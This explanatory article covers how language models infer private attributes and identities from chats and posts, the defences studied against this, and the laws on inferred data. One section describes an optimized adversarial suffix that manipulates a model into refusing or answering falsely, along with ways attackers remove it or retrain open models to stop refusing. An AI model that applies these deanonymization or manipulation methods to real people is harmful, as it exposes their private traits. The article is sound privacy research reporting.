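In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues reported how people react to inferences from their own chats. They built a tool that extracted facts from a user's ChatGPT history, drew inferences from them and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users in the United States rated 215 inferences. The participants chose about half of these, and the tool selected the rest from those it scored as most sensitive.

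Participants were mostly curious. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One participant, on reading that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Comfort was lowest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7, compared with 3.2 when it was intrusive but expected.

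Participants were uncomfortable with about 65% of the inferences they rated inaccurate (22 of roughly 34), but with only 9% of those they rated accurate (15 of 166). One inaccurate inference presented a detail from a pasted job advertisement as a fact about the applicant, and another described a single request as a lasting habit. Participants also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the accurate inferences, often because these concerned family or feelings and the person used ChatGPT mainly for work.

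Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that take actions on the user's behalf, roughly as contextual integrity predicts. However, the questions paired each recipient with a particular purpose, such as advertisers with targeting, so the results don't show whether people objected to the company or to the use.

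The study is a poor guide to public opinion because it had only eighteen participants, who knew AI well and volunteered to have their chats analysed. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT may not draw the same ones. The participants' reasons are more useful than their average ratings, because they show that someone can accept an inference in one context and reject it in another.

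### What language models add to the risk

One reason for doubt is that data brokers already hold much of this information. They sell addresses and records of purchases and locations, and the worst cases above required nothing more. But brokers often guess even age and gender wrong, and their consumer files are unlikely to include what someone wrote under a pseudonym.

Buying data in bulk can also be expensive. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that a group of Colorado Catholics had spent at least $4 million on app data to identify priests who used gay dating apps. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on their agent experiments. The two methods reveal different things, but far more people can afford the second. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's test used models that anyone can download and run, so no company can refuse the request. A model may also identify someone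 without being asked to. When Ko and colleagues requested an ordinary business analysis of two small tables, one of them anonymous, Claude 4.5 matched the person who appeared in both in 77% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 13%.

A model can contribute to harm without guessing anything, by finding public details that few people would have the patience to look for. *Position* gives the example of a ChatGPT research tool that found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to account security questions.

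Many guesses are also poor, and the low rates for real interviews and searches should calm fears that anonymity has ended for everyone. But even a low rate can expose many people in a large dataset. If the 0.094% rate held among ten million people, an attacker could name 9,400 of them for nearly €1 million, or €105 each. That would deter a curious neighbour but not a government. A low average is also little protection for someone an attacker singles out, since the risk depends on how much that person has written and how much about them is online. In one of Lermen and colleagues' tests, which matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, the system found 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

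The last objection is that inference is often useful. A chatbot that notices a likely pregnancy can warn against an unsafe dish, and several of Monteiro and colleagues' participants said they would put up with some discomfort for better help. Comfort rose strongly with perceived usefulness. This is a good argument for letting a chatbot use what it infers to answer the user, but a much weaker one for passing the inference to an advertiser or keeping it afterwards.

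## Can people or software hide the clues?

Redaction is the usual way to make text safer to share. Software searches for text that looks like a place, person, date or number, and masks it. Anyone who has the text can run this software cheaply.

Staab and colleagues redacted the Reddit comments in their study with a commercial tool, Microsoft's Azure Language Service. Under their strict settings, it masked places, organizations, events, dates, ages, currencies and words such as "husband". GPT-4 then guessed the attributes again. Its accuracy on location fell only to about 55%, from about 86% for the original comments. Across the five attributes in this test, accuracy fell from 81% to 54%. The table breaks the result down by how hard the human labellers found each attribute to extract. The counts come from adding up the study's labels.

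| How the comments reveal the attribute | Answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: stated | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41 |
| Level 2: nearly stated | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19 |
| Level 3: takes reasoning | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 14 |
| Level 4: needs a web search | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 32 |
| Level 5: needs both | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 8 |

Redaction becomes less effective from level 1 to level 3 because the tool detects names but can't infer what the rest of the text implies. It masks "Melbourne" but not "hook turn", which points to the same city. Level 4 is an exception because the clue is often a name, such as that of a local event, so the tool masks it. The small loss at level 5 is one answer out of 13, which proves little by itself.

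GPT-4 also got 44% of the level 1 answers right, even though the tool was supposed to mask the statements that revealed them. The tool probably missed some of these statements. A user who names their city in one comment may well also leave clues to it in another, such as a complaint about its traffic.

### What people notice

A careful writer might catch clues that the software misses. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond PII* with 240 American adults. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI, the synthetic forum dataset, and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. The researchers had chosen comments that each revealed only one of these attributes.

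Participants recognized the exposed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random ratings. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% recognized the exposed attribute in all four comments, while 14% missed it in all four. They also saw many risks that weren't there. People would probably notice less in an ordinary chat, where nobody has asked them to look for clues.

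The researchers then told participants which attribute was exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. They gave the same task to ChatGPT and to Rescriber, a tool that removes explicit personal details from messages to chatbots.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with a simple instruction | 50% |
| Participants | 27.6% |
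| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using more general words | 12% |

Rescriber's figures leave out the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to remove. The study had 32 comments, so the two figures work out to six and three successes, or 19% and 9% of all comments. Its designers did not build it to stop inference, so these results test whether ordinary redaction tools are enough. ChatGPT's 50% is probably higher than users would get in practice, because the researchers told it which attribute to hide and what the correct guess was.

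The failed rewrites usually left the important clue in place. One comment described a ghost in the Munich Residenz, a former royal palace, where an executed monarch is said to wander "ornate halls". ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but few famous palaces have such a story, and the model still guessed Munich. A participant succeeded by writing about a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping the word "ornate". In another comment, Rescriber replaced "my wife" with "a family member", but the model still inferred that the writer was married.

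Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing, the most common strategy, blocked the inference in 37% of the rewrites that used it. Deleting words worked in 63%, using more general terms in 67% and adding ambiguity in 71%. These percentages overstate how often the strategies succeed, because the researchers had tried to pick equal numbers of effective and ineffective rewrites. The gap between paraphrasing and the other strategies is more informative. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, which is usually what reveals the attribute.

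### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

If the difficulty is finding the revealing phrase, a model that is good at guessing attributes can help. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built a loop around this idea. One model plays the attacker and guesses the writer's attributes from the text, giving its reasons. A second model reads those reasons and changes the phrases behind them. The attacker then tries again on the new version. If tᵢ is the text in round i, the loop is:

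guesses Aᵢ = attacker(tᵢ)

new text tᵢ₊₁ = rewriter(tᵢ, Aᵢ)

It stops when the attacker can no longer infer anything or after a fixed number of rounds.

Take a comment from their paper, in which someone calls the "left shark thing" hilarious and mentions walking over to see it live after final exams. A redaction tool finds no place name in it. The loop might go like this:

1. The attacker guesses Glendale, Arizona, because "left shark" was a famous moment in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which took place there. The rewriter changes "left shark thing" to "halftime show".
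2. The attacker now guesses an American city with a large stadium, and a student, because of the exams. The rewriter changes "halftime show" to "show" and removes the exams and the walk.
3. The comment now reads "This show is hilarious, I've seen it live." The attacker has nothing specific left to use, and the loop stops.

The last version is safe, but it has lost the joke. A writer might prefer to stop after the first round and accept that a reader can tell they are American.

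The researchers tested the loop on 426 of their Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 in both roles and as the final judge. Without any defence, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly. Azure's redaction reduced this to 66.3%, and five rounds of the loop reduced it to 41.6%. When GPT-4 was repeatedly told to anonymize the text without being given the guesses, five rounds protected the text less than two rounds of the full loop did.

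The remaining 41.6% consists partly of correct guesses about broad facts. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the country in 46% of cases scored by country, but the city in only 1.3% of cases scored by city. Some correct guesses also rely on stereotypes. If a comment discusses shades of lipstick, the model guesses that the writer is a woman even after the rewriter has removed every reference to her sex, and the rewriter could remove that clue only by changing the subject.

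Rewritten text stays more useful than redacted text. Fifty people compared comments treated both ways, and most raters would have used 93% of the rewritten comments in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the redacted ones. But each round of rewriting removes some meaning. Raters gave the comments 0.79 out of 1 for keeping their original meaning after one round, and 0.67 after three.

The writer has to apply this defence before posting, and a company's model will see the original text unless the writer can run a capable model at home. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do the whole job on the user's own device, at about 1% of the cost of the GPT-4o system it learned from. In training, the model writes several versions of a comment, and a frozen copy of it plays the attacker and scores each one:

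privacy = α(1 − share of attributes guessed) + β(1 − attacker's average confidence)

The total reward combines this with a score for readability and meaning, and training favours the versions that score above their group's average. The researchers had to require a minimum length because the model learned to write nearly empty comments, which reveal nothing. On synthetic comments, the trained model removed more private information than loops running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, with a comparable or better overall balance of privacy and usefulness. Another language model judged these results, so it is less certain how human readers would like the rewritten comments.

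Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, set a harder test, in which the attacker can search the web and has to name the person. They used 53 real interviews about using AI, each of which a web-searching model had already traced to a person or a small group. After redaction, the attackers still identified 26 to 40 of the 53, compared with 10 to 12 after Staab and colleagues' rewriting loop.

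The loop had removed standard attributes such as age and occupation, but an unusual project or career path can also identify someone. Li and colleagues therefore had a web-searching model first list every detail that might help identify each speaker. Their system, AURA, masks those passages, writes several sets of replacements and picks the set that reveals least. The main versions reduced the count to between 0 and 7, depending on the version and the attacker. They kept 72% to 76% of the interview information that the researchers thought an analyst would want.

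### Making the attacker's model refuse

Rewriting can only reduce the clues available to a model. In February 2026, Yan and colleagues published a defence that also tries to stop the model from answering. The first part is a rewriting loop that gives the rewriter two extra hints: a list of the words a small model pays most attention to when guessing, and a step-by-step account of how the attacker reached its guess. The second part leaves the comment unchanged and adds a short string of text at the end to make the attacker's model refuse to answer.

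A computer finds this suffix by trial and error. It starts from a phrase the researchers wrote, replaces a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and keeps a change if it raises this score:

score = log P(reply starts with "I") + β log P(next word is "apologize" or "cannot")

A reply that starts with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. The search can take thousands of attempts and requires the model's word probabilities, so the researchers ran it only on models that anyone can download. The table shows accuracy on 525 synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

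| Attacker's model | No defence | Earlier loop | New rewriting | Suffix alone | Rewriting and suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 23.1% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 49.7% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 26.3% | 23.8% | – | – |

The new rewriting method is at most a small improvement over the earlier loop here, and it did slightly worse against GPT-4o. Its advantage was clearer on SynthPAI, where it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for the earlier loop.

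The suffix reduces the attacker's success far more than rewriting does, but the figures near zero exaggerate how much it hides, because an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess at random. When Yan and colleagues gave the attacker credit for such guesses, success on the three downloadable models rose to between 13% and 18%. For an attribute with two options, random guessing is right half the time under any defence, so rewriting alone hid gender about as well as possible when it reduced Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 79% to 53%.

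A writer also can't know which model an attacker will use, so the researchers tested whether a single suffix could work across models. They searched for one that worked on three Llama models, then tried it on two newer Llama models that weren't used in the search. Accuracy fell from 33.1% to 6.9% on one and from 54.1% to zero on the other. These results are encouraging but limited to the Llama family. The paper gives no results for the suffix on GPT-4o or Gemini.

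An attacker who suspects a suffix can remove it. When GPT-4o first removed odd-looking text from the comments, accuracy rose to 23.6% for Llama 2 7B and 33.9% for Llama 3.1. Yan and colleagues still call the defence robust because these figures are well below those for undefended text. But an attacker with access to GPT-4o would have little reason to use a weaker model, since GPT-4o can make the guesses itself.

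Some models follow instructions so closely that they start to refuse and then answer anyway. For one of these, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the researchers searched for a suffix that made the model give a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This reduced its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. The suffix hides the true answer, but someone may act on the false one.

Software rated comments with and without the suffix as 98% similar in meaning. That score does not measure what other people would think of a comment that ends in partly random text.

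### What companies can refuse

A company could train its model to refuse requests to infer personal attributes, which would protect people who don't know such inference is possible. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of their requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so a safety filter unrelated to privacy may have triggered them.

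More recent evidence shows no improvement. Li and colleagues saw no refusals from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini 3 Flash, although they asked these models to work out who an interviewee was, which is more intrusive than guessing an age. They did not use an Anthropic model as the attacker, and newer models may behave differently. Part of the difficulty is that the request looks harmless. Staab and colleagues, for example, presented the task as a guessing game. Also, a model that refused every question about what a text implies about its author would be of little use to a historian or a novelist.

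Refusals can't stop someone who runs an open model, one whose weights anyone can download. The request never leaves that person's computer, so no company can block it or close an account. If the model refuses, the user can retrain it until it stops refusing, or switch to an older version that doesn't refuse. Llama 2, which refused nothing in 2023, is still available. The same retraining would weaken the suffix defence, which depends on the attacker's model refusing.

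### Keeping personal data on the device

A model that runs entirely on the user's own phone or laptop sends nothing to a company, so the company has no data to draw inferences from. But such a model has to be small, which makes its answers worse. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, measured this using questions that people had posted online, with each person's earlier posts as a profile. Small models given the profile scored slightly lower on average than larger remote models without it.

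Salemi and Zamani's own system, released in January 2026, divides the work. The remote model sees only the question and drafts ten tokens of an answer. A small model on the user's device, which can read the profile, checks them one by one. It accepts a token if

P(drafted token) ÷ P(its own favourite token) ≥ 0.05

and otherwise substitutes its favourite and sends the corrected text back, after filtering out details such as phone numbers and email addresses. The remote model continues from there. When one user asked how to cope with failing academically, the remote model drafted a generic opening, and the local model changed it to mention the user's earlier successes and heavy course load.

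The answers scored 90% to 96% as high as those of a remote model with the whole profile. A remote model with no personal information already reached about 86%, so the system closed only about half of the gap. An answer took 23.6 seconds on average. The method does not yet work with GPT or Gemini, because their services don't let an outside program correct a half-finished answer in this way.

Salemi and Zamani then tested what the remote company could still infer. For 200 questions, an attacking model had to pick the right value of one attribute, such as the user's religion, occupation or political leaning, from five options.

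| What the company sees | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 20% |
| The question alone | 55% |
| The question and the jointly written answer | 58.5% |
| The whole profile | 100% |

The system itself leaks little, since the difference between 55% and 58.5% is seven questions out of 200. Mainly, the content of the question revealed the attribute. The wording hardly mattered, because the attacker did about as well when the researchers had a model paraphrase each question before sending it.

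Every defence for chatbots is limited because users have to include details to get a good answer. Someone posting on a forum can make a comment vaguer, and it only becomes less vivid. But a woman who wants recipes without soft cheese or raw fish has to mention those foods, even though they may reveal that she is pregnant. Her only complete protection is to ask a model that runs on her own device.

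### Warnings, deletion and memory settings

People might think more carefully about sending a message if software first showed them what it reveals. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a first step towards such software. Researchers collected nearly 250,000 real messages to chatbots in several languages. An AI system judged whether each message revealed something private, marked more than 150,000 phrases that did, and explained what they revealed. The researchers then used this data to train small detectors that could run on a phone. Shaojie Tang, one of the authors, says these can detect privacy risks better than much larger general models in the cloud.

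The university calls the work preliminary and does not report whether a warning changes what people send. Too many warnings could make people ignore them. In the donated ChatGPT histories, a model found personal information in about a third of all messages, and people would soon turn off a tool that interrupted them that often. A tool that checks one message at a time would also miss attributes that only become clear over several months.

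Deletion protects users by limiting how much text is available for comparison. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, a longer gap between a user's known conversations and an anonymous one could make them harder to link. A service that deletes chats after a month would have only recent ones to compare. But short retention does little to hide attributes that show up early, as gender did in the donated histories. It would help more with country and age, which became noticeably easier to guess as the histories grew.

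Turning off a chatbot's memory protects people less than deleting their chats, because the company keeps the chats and could analyse them again. It may still prevent an awkward remark or a recommendation based on a wrong guess. Wang and colleagues cite a British study by Malki and colleagues in which people rarely used chatbots' privacy controls and often misunderstood what deleting their data would do.

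### Text that stays public

Unlike private chats, which a company can delete, public posts can't be reliably withdrawn. The writer decides what to hide when posting, but an attacker can analyse the post years later with a better model. The first study by Staab and colleagues used Reddit comments from a public archive, written between 2012 and early 2016. The commenters could not have checked them against GPT-4, which appeared in 2023.

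Stronger models recover more from the same protected text. When Yan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite their synthetic comments, Llama 2 7B guessed 22% of the attributes correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 34%. Testing only on Llama would have underestimated the risk by about a third. The best models' accuracy on ordinary guessing has not clearly risen since 2023, so future gains may come more from searching the web and connecting accounts. The interviews whose protection held up in the rewriting loop but failed against a web search suggest this.

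Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh found one way a rewrite can hide a clue from today's attackers but not from stronger ones later. In one version of their training, they penalized their model only when the attacker guessed correctly. The model learned to keep the clue and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger attacker could still use it. When they penalized every confident guess, right or wrong, the model learned to delete the clue.

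Deleting a revealing detail protects the author for longer than disguising it, because future models can't read what isn't there, though they may find the same detail in the author's other posts. Staab and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee against an attacker with a better model or more background knowledge. Methods based on differential privacy do offer a mathematical guarantee. They add random changes to limit how much the output can depend on any single piece of the input. But Li and colleagues point out that changes large enough to give strong protection often make long texts incoherent, and that attackers can sometimes reconstruct part of the original even then.

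## What do laws and company rules say about inferred data?

Writers can only hide the clues in their own text, but the law can also restrict the companies that read it. Most of the relevant rules are older than today's language models and seldom mention inference explicitly.

A man might ask a chatbot for hotels in Sitges, a Spanish resort popular with gay travellers, then for the lyrics to some show tunes, and then for advice on telling his parents something difficult. He never says he is gay, but the service could infer it, store the label and use it to choose his ads. This example is hypothetical in the EU, because no published audit has found a chatbot service doing this and OpenAI initially left the EU out of its personalized ads.

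### Is the guess personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The label is personal data because it relates to one account holder. The general pattern that people who book hotels in Sitges are more often gay than average is not personal data, because it relates to nobody in particular until someone applies it to this man.

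Older rulings left some doubt about whether inferences are personal data. In 2014, the EU's highest court held that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not personal data, although the facts in it were. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data. A label for someone's sexuality is much more like the examiner's comments, since it is an assessment of a particular person.

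The GDPR defines "profiling" as the automated evaluation of people's characteristics, such as their interests or behaviour. It allows profiling if the company has one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. Article 22 sets stricter conditions for fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. Showing someone an advertisement for a cruise would rarely have such effects.

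### Facts that the data only implies

Article 9 is a bigger obstacle for the service. It prohibits processing special category data, which includes ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For commercial advertising, the only realistic exception is explicit consent.

The man's messages don't state his orientation, so it matters whether Article 9 covers inferred facts. The leading ruling is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued in 2022. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission had to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can deduce a man's orientation from a male partner's name, such as Jonas, even though the name is not sensitive in itself.

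The CJEU rejected a narrow reading of Article 9 that had some support in the wording. The article prohibits processing data "revealing" ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. "Revealing" suggests that deduction counts, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link, so on the narrow reading the law would protect an inferred ethnicity but perhaps not an inferred orientation. The court disagreed, partly because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" something about a person's health. It also reasoned that leaving out indirect disclosures would defeat the purpose of the stronger protection.

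The CJEU has since applied the same reasoning to companies. *Case C-252/21*, about Meta, concerned a social network that collects data on visits to other websites and apps and links it to users' accounts. The court held that this counts as processing special category data if it can reveal a sensitive fact about the user or someone else.

The CJEU addressed incorrect inferences in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about a pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The court held that customers' orders were health data even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves. It added that the GDPR's prohibition on processing health data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.

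Article 9 therefore still covers the label even if the man in the example is straight. Mainz found it odd to say that a false belief violates someone's privacy, but the court did not have to settle that question. The court treats the processing itself as dangerous because of the risk to the person, whether or not it reveals a secret.

### How weak can a clue be?

Read literally, these rulings could make almost any long chat history special category data, since a capable model could deduce something sensitive from most such histories. A service might then need explicit consent just to answer questions about hotels. But the court's cases all involved fairly strong evidence, such as a partner's name or an order for medicine. None involved a clue as weak as Liking a pop singer, and the court has not said how likely a deduction must be to count.

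The uncertainty affects the messages more than the label. PANELFIT's *Focussing on profiling issues*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, advises that anyone who infers special category data has the same duties as if they had processed such data from the start. Once the service records someone as "gay", that label is itself sensitive information, even if only 15% of such labels are right. A milder name, such as "interested in LGBT travel", probably would not help, because a reader could infer the same thing just as easily. Facebook's defence that "ethnic affinity" described interests and not race would have the same problem in the EU.

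A system that never creates a label is harder to classify. Suppose it learns only that people whose chats resemble the man's click on certain cruises, and it shows him those cruises. It treats him much as if it had labelled him, but there is no record of what it inferred. One could argue from the rulings that the law covers this case too, since the choice of ad may itself reveal his orientation, but the rulings do not settle the question.

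Britain kept the wording of Article 9 when it left the EU but is not bound by these later rulings. According to guidance from its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the organization draws it deliberately. A shop's mailing list is not special category data just because the shop could guess some customers' ethnicity from their surnames. If the shop profiles customers by surname to target an ethnic group, the stricter rules apply even if many of its guesses are wrong. This test is easier to apply to everyday records, but it protects people less against accidental exposure, as in the Lithuanian case.

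### A fine for passing on the name of an app

The closest enforcement case to the example ended in October 2026. *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), published by the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators, reports that Norway's data protection authority fined the advertising company Xandr, now part of Microsoft, over data about users of the gay dating app Grindr. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. Xandr took part in real-time bidding, in which advertisers compete in automated auctions for ad space while an app loads. It handled at least the phone's advertising ID, its IP address and the fact that the person was using Grindr. The regulator held that these were data about sexual orientation and that Xandr needed explicit consent.

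Xandr relied on consent that Grindr had collected, which was invalid. It argued that it was only following Grindr's instructions, according to the full decision as reported in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* (Rijo, 2026). The regulator replied that each company must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own use of the data. By the same reasoning, an advertising network that received the man's label from a chatbot service would have to check for itself that he had agreed to its use of the label.

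The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained in January 2020, the conduct covered by the case ended that April, and the decision came almost seven years after the complaint. The regulator found that Xandr had deleted documentation while it knew it was under investigation. Xandr can still appeal. Using Grindr comes so close to disclosing a person's sexual orientation that the regulator did not have to decide how the law treats a statistical guess.

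Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, goes further than the GDPR by forbidding online platforms to target ads by profiling users with special category data, even if they consent. However, it defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a chatbot that talks with each user privately may not fit that definition. The man's consent could therefore permit ad targeting in a chatbot that would be illegal on a social network.

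### Seeing, correcting and deleting the label

PANELFIT's *Fairness with respect to data subjects' rights* explains that the right of access covers inferred data and the segments a company has placed someone in, as well as the data the person supplied. To use this right fully, a person has to suspect that the company has inferred something about them and trust that its answer is complete.

Correcting the label is harder. *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* points out that a person must supply objectively verifiable evidence that the new label is accurate. A man wrongly labelled gay has no document that proves he is straight, the way a birth certificate proves his age. If the service recorded "62% likely to be gay", it could even reply that the entry is an accurate record of its calculation.

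Deletion and objection are more promising because they don't require proof. He can withdraw his consent and ask the company to erase the label, or demand erasure by arguing that the processing was unlawful. He can also object to direct marketing and any profiling done for it, and the company must stop without weighing its interests against his. But if the company keeps the chats, it can make the same inference again.

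These rights apply against organizations. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it may not cover a jealous acquaintance who pastes the man's messages into a model and tells nobody. Laws on harassment or stalking could apply if the acquaintance acted on the result.

### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have reserved the strictest protection for data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would largely have undone the ruling in C-184/20. The Commission removed this change before publishing the proposal, and the chair of the EDPB was "quite relieved", according to Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

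The published version still narrowed the definition of personal data, so information would not necessarily be personal for one company just because another could identify the person. An advertising firm that received the label with a device number but no name might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The member states resisted this change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop it, along with the proposed redesign of Article 22. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), reports that on October 21 the governments agreed on a position that keeps the existing definition.

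That position is more permissive about AI. noyb, the campaign group of the privacy activist Max Schrems, warns in *AI* (2026) that a new Article 88bis would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data "in the context of AI". That data could include decades-old chats and information about people who were never the company's customers. noyb calls the remaining safeguards empty because they only repeat existing duties.

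If noyb is right about the text, a company would find it much easier to analyse the man's chats. It might still not be allowed to label him gay, because a legitimate interest satisfies Article 6 but does not lift the separate prohibition in Article 9. The governments' text also allows sensitive data in AI training, with safeguards, but training a model on his chats is different from using them to choose his ads.

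These changes are not yet law. The European Parliament must settle its position before negotiations with the governments can begin, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a running collection of reports by the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. It also summarized a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

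### Why the AI Act's ban does not reach text

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that categorize individuals from their biometric data to infer their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other traits. The Act defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A face or a voice recording can supply such data. The ban does not cover what the service did, because the clue in a request for hotels in Sitges lies in what the words mean.

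The distinction can produce odd results. The ban would apply if the chatbot inferred the man's orientation from the sound of his voice, but not if it drew the same conclusion from a transcript. The Commission's 2025 guidelines draw a similar line for emotion recognition, where the way someone types can count as biometric data but what they write does not. Writing style is arguably a behavioural characteristic too, but treating it as biometric would extend the definition well beyond the Commission's examples.

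Some parts of the Act still apply to text inference. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. This rule might cover a system that used someone's chats to infer that they were deep in debt, then steered them towards ruinous loans. Against ordinary advertising, the man has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

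### California's opt-out

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and among state laws, California's is the most explicit about inferences. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. In 2022, the state's attorney general advised that this includes inferences a business generates internally, even from public records. Californians can therefore ask to see what a business has inferred about them, though it need not reveal trade secrets such as the algorithm it used.

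In California, sexual orientation and ethnic origin also count as sensitive personal information, which consumers can tell a business to use only for limited purposes. This right does not apply when the business isn't trying to infer characteristics about the person. The protection can therefore depend on the company's aim, which makes no difference in the EU. The right fairly clearly applies in the man's case, since the service was trying to infer his orientation.

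California's protection is weaker than the EU's in two other respects. The service can use the label until he objects, whereas Article 9 would require his explicit consent first. The CCPA's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which arguably excludes inferences the business made. He can also ask for a correction, but would face the same difficulty of proof as in Europe. The right to opt out of having data shared for advertising may not help him, because it concerns ads based on activity across different businesses, and this service uses its own chats.

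California regulations that took effect in January 2026 require businesses to assess the risks of processing sensitive information. They also set rules for automated systems that make significant decisions about people, which businesses must follow from January 2027. Advertising does not count as a significant decision, so the rules for automated systems would not apply to the man's cruise ads.

Some states cover particular inferences more directly. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health information that a company derives from non-health data, including by machine learning. If the woman who asked for recipes without soft cheese lived in Seattle, the act would protect an inference that she was pregnant, and the company would generally need her consent to collect or share it for anything beyond the service she requested.

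### Federal action on location data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has acted against several companies that sold location data. Its 2024 complaint against the data broker X-Mode described an audience of people who had visited certain specialists' offices in the Columbus, Ohio, area and then a pharmacy. That year the FTC also accused the broker Mobilewalla of building audiences of pregnant women, Hispanic churchgoers and LGBTQ people. The resulting orders restrict the sale of data about sensitive places such as clinics and churches. FTC orders normally last 20 years, but they bind only the companies named in them.

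FTC commissioners also disagreed in the Mobilewalla case about whether the law restricts inference itself. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became FTC chair in January 2025, supported acting against the sale of precise location data without consent. But he objected to the claims about sorting people by sensitive characteristics, arguing that the law does not limit how a company analyses data it obtained lawfully. His argument is close to Mainz's philosophical one, and it would leave the man with little federal protection, since he gave the chatbot his messages willingly.

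Since April 2025, the Justice Department has also restricted bulk sales of precise location data and other sensitive data to China, Russia and several other countries. The rule is meant to protect national security and does not stop an American company from profiling Americans.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law gives people too little control over what companies conclude about them. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" that would cover high-risk inferences, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used to make important decisions.

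Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the input data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and why the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge the result afterwards.

The company would have to justify using the man's request for help with his parents as a basis for choosing advertisements. It would probably fail, however accurate its guesses were. The proposal also addresses the weakness of the right to correction, because the company would have to show that its inference is reasonable, instead of the man having to prove it false.

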